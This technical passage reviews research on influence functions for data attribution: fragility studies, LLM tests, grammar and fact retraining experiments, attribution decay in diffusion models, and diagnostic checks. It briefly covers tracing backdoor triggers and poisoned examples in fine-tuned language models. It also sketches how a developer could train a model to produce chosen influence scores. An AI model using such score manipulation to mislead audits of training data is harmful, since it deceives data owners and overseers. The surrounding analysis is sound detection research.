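Koh and Liang reported good agreement between influence scores and retraining for one small convolutional network with about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) tested how widely this agreement held. They began with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, and used networks small enough that they could invert the exact Hessian. After training for 60,000 steps, they removed one example at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the trained weights. For the most influential sixth of the training examples, they compared the predicted and actual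 changes in loss on the worst-classified test flower.

The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and networks with eight layers did considerably worse than shallow ones. An approximate solver was only slightly less accurate than the exact inverse, so solver error was a minor problem here.

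The two networks in the weight-decay comparison also differed in their training loss, the flatness of their minima and the formula used to score them. The Hessian was singular without weight decay, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 when scoring that network.

For larger networks, they took the 40 most influential training images for one test image and retrained briefly without each one in turn. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

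| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Weight decay helped every network on digits, but three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. All the networks used the same decay strength, which may not have suited some of them. Each correlation was computed from only 40 removals for a single test image, so a true correlation of 0.3 could easily come out anywhere between 0 and 0.55. Many of the differences between networks may therefore be due to chance.

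The correlation depended as much on the test image as on the network. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It also fell sharply when Basu and colleagues removed training images with low influence scores instead of the most influential ones. Noise in the retraining could explain part of that fall, because it hides small effects more easily than large ones.

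K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether scores agree between models that differ only in their random choices. They trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using 1,000 training images. For each of 200 test images, they compared the scores from pairs of models that differed in initial weights, data order or batch size. One of the methods they tested, representer points, multiplies the model's error on a training example by the similarity of the last hidden layer's activations. The table gives average Spearman correlations.

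| Score | Different initial weights | Different data order | Different batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Influence function | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Representer points | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

Two sets of leave-one-out retraining results, meant to serve as the correct answers, hardly agreed with each other. K and Søgaard conclude that a leave-one-out effect makes sense only for convex problems. A later reply argues that leave-one-out effects are merely noisy, which would also explain their results, since each effect came from a single pair of runs. The networks classified at least 95% of test images correctly, so most effects on the loss were probably tiny.

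Noise in the retraining can't explain the disagreement between influence functions, because computing them involves no retraining. K and Søgaard used the exact inverse Hessian and found that small changes in the damping altered the scores a lot, which suggests that the loss has flat directions. Representer points and the two gradient scores were the most stable methods but the worst at finding deliberately poisoned examples. Stability alone doesn't show that a method works, since a score that ignored the trained model would be perfectly stable. Averaging over several models made all the methods more stable, and averaged TracIn scores were the best at finding poisoned examples.

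Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth and attributed the effect reported earlier to a lack of repetition. But after removing an example, they retrained only the last layer, and they computed influence from that layer's gradients alone. With the earlier layers frozen, this is logistic regression on fixed features, and its loss is convex however deep the network is. The experiment therefore does not show that depth is harmless when all the layers are retrained.

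On handwritten digits, Epifano and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and real changes fell sharply for larger networks. They suspected that the retraining test was as much at fault as the influence scores. In one network, the test loss jumped up and down during retraining, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They also objected to rank correlation, because it was about 0.85 both for a network whose predicted changes matched the real ones and for one whose predictions were far off. They conclude that such tests had not shown whether influence functions are fragile or accurate.

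### Language models and the expected answer

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended the debate to language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and tested the attribution methods on three tasks: tracing a harmful answer to harmful training examples, tracing an answer to training examples of the same class, and tracing backdoor behaviour to examples with the same trigger phrase.

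The comparison covered four methods: a gradient dot product, LiSSA, DataInf, and representation similarity. DataInf uses a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activations on two texts and needs no gradients. The table shows how often the top-ranked training example for Llama-2 came from the expected group.

| Task | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
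|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 50% of data | 95% | 95% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of data | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Five emotions | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Ten grammatical transformations | 14% | 15% | 39% | 100% |
| Ten kinds of arithmetic problem | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72% | 72% | 73% | 100% |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26% | 100% |

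When 8% of the data was harmful, a random choice would have been right about 8% of the time. The gradient product and LiSSA were right far less often, so their scores systematically favoured harmless examples, possibly because a few of those examples had very large gradients. For example, both methods attributed an answer about insider trading to an explanation of linear regression.

These accuracies assume that the most influential example comes from the same group as the test question. Li and colleagues did not check this by removing examples and retraining. Representation similarity is well suited to such a test because a text about one crime resembles a text about another, but it would give a similar text a high score even if the model had never trained on it. As a partial check, they fine-tuned fresh models on only the examples that each method selected. For emotions and grammar, the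 examples selected by representation similarity gave the best models. This shows that those examples are useful for teaching the task, but not that the method predicts what happens when they are missing.

Li and colleagues propose three causes for the failures, one of which is approximation error. They argue that when the Hessian has low rank, the damped inverse $(H + \lambda I)^{-1}$ is close to $I/\lambda$, so the Hessian hardly affects the scores. This holds in flat directions, but in a direction with curvature $h$ the damped inverse is $1/(h+\lambda)$, which is only about 1% of $1/\lambda$ when $h = 100\lambda$. Training gradients lie mainly in curved directions, so low rank alone doesn't make the Hessian irrelevant. LiSSA and the gradient product gave nearly identical results, which suggests that LiSSA's Hessian had little effect, but heavy damping or too few solver steps could have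 caused that.

Another proposed cause is unfinished training. During fine-tuning, the gradient-based methods had poor and unstable accuracy, while representation similarity stayed accurate. This fits the explanation, but gradients also shrink and change direction as the model learns, and the experiment does not separate the two possible causes.

The last cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in parameters need not reflect changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful examples moved Llama-2's parameters by a distance of 0.13 and raised the success rate of harmful requests by 91 percentage points. Fine-tuning on harmless examples moved them by the same distance but raised the rate by only 0.24 points. However, an influence function also depends on the direction of the move, so the predicted effects of two moves of equal length can differ greatly.

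The experiments are good evidence that these implementations, applied to the loss on the test example, are unreliable for finding harmful fine-tuning data. They are weaker evidence against the influence formula itself, because the solver, the damping and the output measure are also possible causes.

### Removing a property from the corpus

Sindlinger and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using retraining to establish which kind of data a model had learned from. They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text and studied four grammatical patterns. Their method has three steps:

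1. A grammatical parser finds every training sentence with the pattern, such as a reflexive pronoun, and the researchers set these sentences aside.
2. They train one model on the whole corpus and another, from the same initial weights, on the corpus without those sentences. Both models then judge pairs such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself".
3. They keep only the pairs that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong, and test whether influence scores for these pairs point to the sentences that were set aside.

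The table shows the results of the second and third steps for the largest model. Random guessing would get half of the pairs right.

| Pattern | Example | Full model | Filtered model | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
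| Question word order | Which girls ran? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |

Filtering removed most of what the model had learned about reflexives, but hardly affected what it had learned about quantifiers after "there". Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that the filter missed some sentences and that the quantifier pattern is easy to learn from the few that remained.

They then ranked five million training sentences for each pair by the difference between their influence on the correct sentence and on the incorrect one. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that does not use the model. It ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern.

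| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Words that need a negation | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | below K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | below K-FAC |
| Question word order | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | about equal to K-FAC |

K-FAC did best of the three influence methods on every pattern. Gradient similarity came last on three of them, but TrackStar did far worse on question word order. BM25 got a perfect score because the two sentences differ only in "himself" and "herself", and a keyword search easily finds sentences that contain the right word. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a method has found the sentences that changed the model.

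A low score doesn't prove the opposite either. Many sentences that K-FAC ranked highly contained only part of the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could teach the model to match a pronoun to "boy", yet it counts as a miss. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, removing influential sentences that lacked the tested pattern lowered accuracy, which supports this reading.

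If the rankings reflected only shared vocabulary, precision should be the same whether or not the model had learned a pair from the filtered sentences. In nearly every setting, precision was higher for the pairs it had learned from them, so the scores contain some information about learning. The difference was small for reflexives and question word order.

Facts were much harder. Sindlinger and colleagues used relations such as "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" and counted a fact as learned only if the model chose the right answer in all three wordings of the fact. For each fact, they removed every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned just one if that name was fairly rare in the corpus.

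A model trained on Wikipedia recalled 20.5% of the 3,221 facts with enough support in its training data. When it was retrained without the supporting sentences, it still recalled 17.3%. Removing those sentences sometimes improved its answers. Without Warsaw in the training data, for example, the model no longer confused it with Prague when asked for the Czech capital. Only 261 facts passed the test, which required the full model to recall the fact and the retrained model to fail.

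For such facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names, or at most 35% for the model trained on openly licensed text. TrackStar did best, followed closely by K-FAC, and both beat BM25. The comparison is somewhat unfair to BM25, because subtracting the score for a wrong answer leaves it only the answer's name to search for. BM25 improved substantially when it ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

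In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these may be truly influential, because a model can guess a capital by favouring a city it has often seen. Others probably come from the scoring method. Sindlinger and colleagues divide each gradient by its norm, which gives a single name a lot of weight in very short sentences. About 22% were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23."

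The retraining in this study shows that the model learned something from a group of sentences, but not which of those sentences mattered. The study also used only one random seed per data size, so it does not show how much the rankings would change between runs.

### Effects too small to detect

Retraining becomes a weaker test as data sets grow, because each example has less weight. Epifano and colleagues note that removing one flower from the Iris data set changes the weights in the loss by about 0.0066, while removing one handwritten digit from the full training set changes them by about 0.000016.

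Suppose that removing an example changes the average output by $\delta$, and that outputs vary between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $m$ runs with the example and $m$ without it gives an estimate of $\delta$ with standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For $\delta$ to be twice this error, one needs

$$m = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

If $\delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$ with 10,000 training examples, the test needs 800 runs of each kind. With 100,000 examples, $\delta$ is roughly ten times smaller, so the test needs about 80,000 of each. Removing a group of $k$ similar examples multiplies the effect by at least about $k$, which divides the number of runs needed by at least about $k^2$.

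Basu and colleagues tested influence functions on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs. For each of two test images, they retrained the model without each of the 50 most influential training images in turn. The correlations between the actual and predicted changes in loss were below 0.15. They then trained the original model for two more passes over the full dataset, and the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. Such changes could easily outweigh the effect of removing one photograph among 1.2 million, so the low correlations are weak evidence of whether the influence scores are accurate.

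An effect can also be negligible without any noise. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (2026), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT studied image generators whose training data they could delete exactly. They built each generator from many parts trained on different portions of the data. This design replaces the usual retraining, as MIT's *When AI art has no author* explains. To remove a training image, they switched off the parts trained on it and generated the picture again with everything else unchanged. According to Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources*, Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 models from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits and confirmed that switching off parts gives the same answer as retraining.

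Dai and Gifford measured each generated picture's counterfactual radius, which is how far the picture can change when a piece of training data is removed. They tested 24 generators trained on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven collections, comparing pictures both pixel by pixel and by meaning. The average radius fell as an inverse power of the number of training images, which they call attribution decay. Kaptur reports that, for a generator trained on 50,000 artworks, removing everything by the painter Thomas Jones left a generated picture essentially unchanged.

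Redundancy is a likely reason. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that a generator might still produce something like a famous painting without the original if the training data contained traces of it. Those traces would mask the removal, just as a second ten in a list of numbers masks the removal of the first. Removing any single image can therefore have a small effect even if removing all the related images together would have a large one.

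A perfect influence function would give every training image a score close to zero for such a picture. Sorting the images by score could still put them in the correct order, but the top image would explain almost nothing, and rank correlations such as the LDS would not reveal this. Choosing the most similar-looking image instead does not solve the problem. Dai and Gifford's earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), reports that visual similarity and the effect of removal diverge when training sets are large.

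The findings come from a special design that combines many parts, and combining them may itself make a generator less sensitive to any one image. The test on small sets of digits does not show whether the decay is equally fast in a single large model.

### Training a model to give chosen scores

Influence scores can also mislead because someone has deliberately manipulated them. Attribution has been proposed as a way to decide how much to pay the owners of training data, and a developer who pays by influence would have a reason to lower some owners' scores.

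Suppose a model with two inputs and four weights predicts

$$a_1 b_1 x_1 + a_2 b_2 x_2,$$

and the training data determine that both products should be 1. Setting all four weights to 1 achieves this. So does setting $a_1 = 3$ and $b_1 = \tfrac13$, which gives the same prediction for every possible input. But the dot product of the prediction's gradients for inputs $x$ and $x'$ is

$$(a_1^2 + b_1^2)\, x_1 x_1' + (a_2^2 + b_2^2)\, x_2 x_2'.$$

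A model makes equal errors on two training examples, P at $(2, 0)$ and Q at $(0, 3)$, and the test input is $(1, 1)$. In the first version of the model, gradient similarity is proportional to 4 for P and 6 for Q, so Q ranks higher. In the second version, P's score rises to about 18 while Q's stays at 6.

A developer can choose between the two versions by setting the initial weights. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps $a_1^2 - b_1^2$ constant, so a large initial $a_1$ leads to the second version. In a bigger model, the developer could add a term to the training loss that penalises any difference between the current scores and the desired ones. The optimiser can reduce this penalty along flat directions with little loss of accuracy.

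In this example, the undamped pseudoinverse of the Gauss-Newton Hessian gives the same scores for both versions, because the curvature grows with the gradients. With damping, these changes no longer fully offset each other, so the scores can still differ between versions. Retraining to convergence without P or Q would give the same result for both versions, because the remaining data determine the new products in the same way.

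### Finding the assumption that failed

A poor correlation with retraining doesn't reveal which assumption to repair. Several checks can narrow this down, and most of them need no retraining.

For a classifier, one can first test for near-ties by comparing the gap between the top two scores with the predicted effect of removal on that gap. For the hard margin of the leading class, the relevant gap is between the second and third scores. A wide gap rules out a change of leader or runner-up for small removals, while a narrow gap is a reason to attribute each score separately.

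The length of the training loss's gradient should be near zero at a minimum, but its value is hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues measured 20.2 for their ImageNet model and 15.9 for a standard pretrained one, and in neither case does the number reveal how much further training would change a given output. A more informative check is to average the influence scores of all the training examples:

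$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n I_f(z_i) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} \nabla R(\hat\theta).$$

This average is zero at a minimum of the loss, because the gradient on the right is zero there. Elsewhere, it estimates how far the output would still move if training continued to the minimum. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influences at the mean add up to zero. If training stops early at 2, they are $-1$, $0$, $1$ and $8$, and their average of 2 is the distance left to the mean of 4. The predicted effect of removing the 10 is also 2 in size, so it is no larger than the error from unfinished training. A method that follows the training run is then a better choice. If the loss is regularised, the sum must include the regulariser's gradient.

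The next quantities to check are the smallest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which the Lanczos method can estimate from repeated Hessian-vector products. An eigenvalue below zero by more than the numerical error shows that training stopped short of a minimum, and is a reason to use the Gauss-Newton Hessian. Eigenvalues near zero are harmful only if the output depends on the parameters along the corresponding eigenvectors. This can be tested by comparing $u^\top H u$ with $\lambda\|u\|^2$, where $u = (H + \lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f$ is the vector that the influence calculation has already produced. If $\lambda\|u\|^2$ is much larger, the damping determines the score more than the training data do.

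Recomputing the scores with the damping $\lambda$ ten times weaker and ten times stronger tests the same thing directly. If the sizes and order stay the same, the scores come from well-curved directions. If the sizes change roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$ but the order stays the same, the damping may have replaced the Hessian with the identity, in which case the order will match gradient similarity. If the order changes, the data do not determine a ranking for this output. Comparing full rankings can reveal differences that summary measures hide. Sindlinger and colleagues found rank correlations as low as 0.20 between two ways of applying EK-FAC, although their precision differed by at most six percentage points.

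Comparing scores across seeds shows whether a score is specific to one run or typical of the training procedure. If the scores disagree, an attribution may still be right for the model it was computed for, but one shouldn't use it to choose data for the next model without averaging scores over several runs. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because scores can be stable but unhelpful, as K and Søgaard's gradient scores were.

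Removing a few training examples and training again is the most informative check, but it also takes the most compute. Removing groups of examples gives clearer results than removing single ones, and the groups should include high-scoring, low-scoring and randomly chosen examples. Repeating the original training with a different seed and nothing removed shows how large a change must be to count as an effect of the removal. It helps to test each group in three ways: reducing its weight by a tenth and continuing to train, removing it completely and continuing to train, and removing it and training from scratch. For the first two, one should also continue training without any change, using the same data order, and subtract the result of that run from the test result.

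| Weight reduced by a tenth | Removed, training continued | Removed, trained from scratch | Likely cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Hessian, damping or unfinished training |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Removal is too large a change for a straight line |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Retraining reaches a different minimum |
| Right | Right | Right | None found for groups of this size |

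In the first case, a better solver or a derivative along the training run may help. In the second, the Newton step or rescaled scores correct part of the error. In the third, a more accurate Hessian will not make the scores match a model trained from scratch, but the scores can still predict how the existing model would respond to further training without the group.
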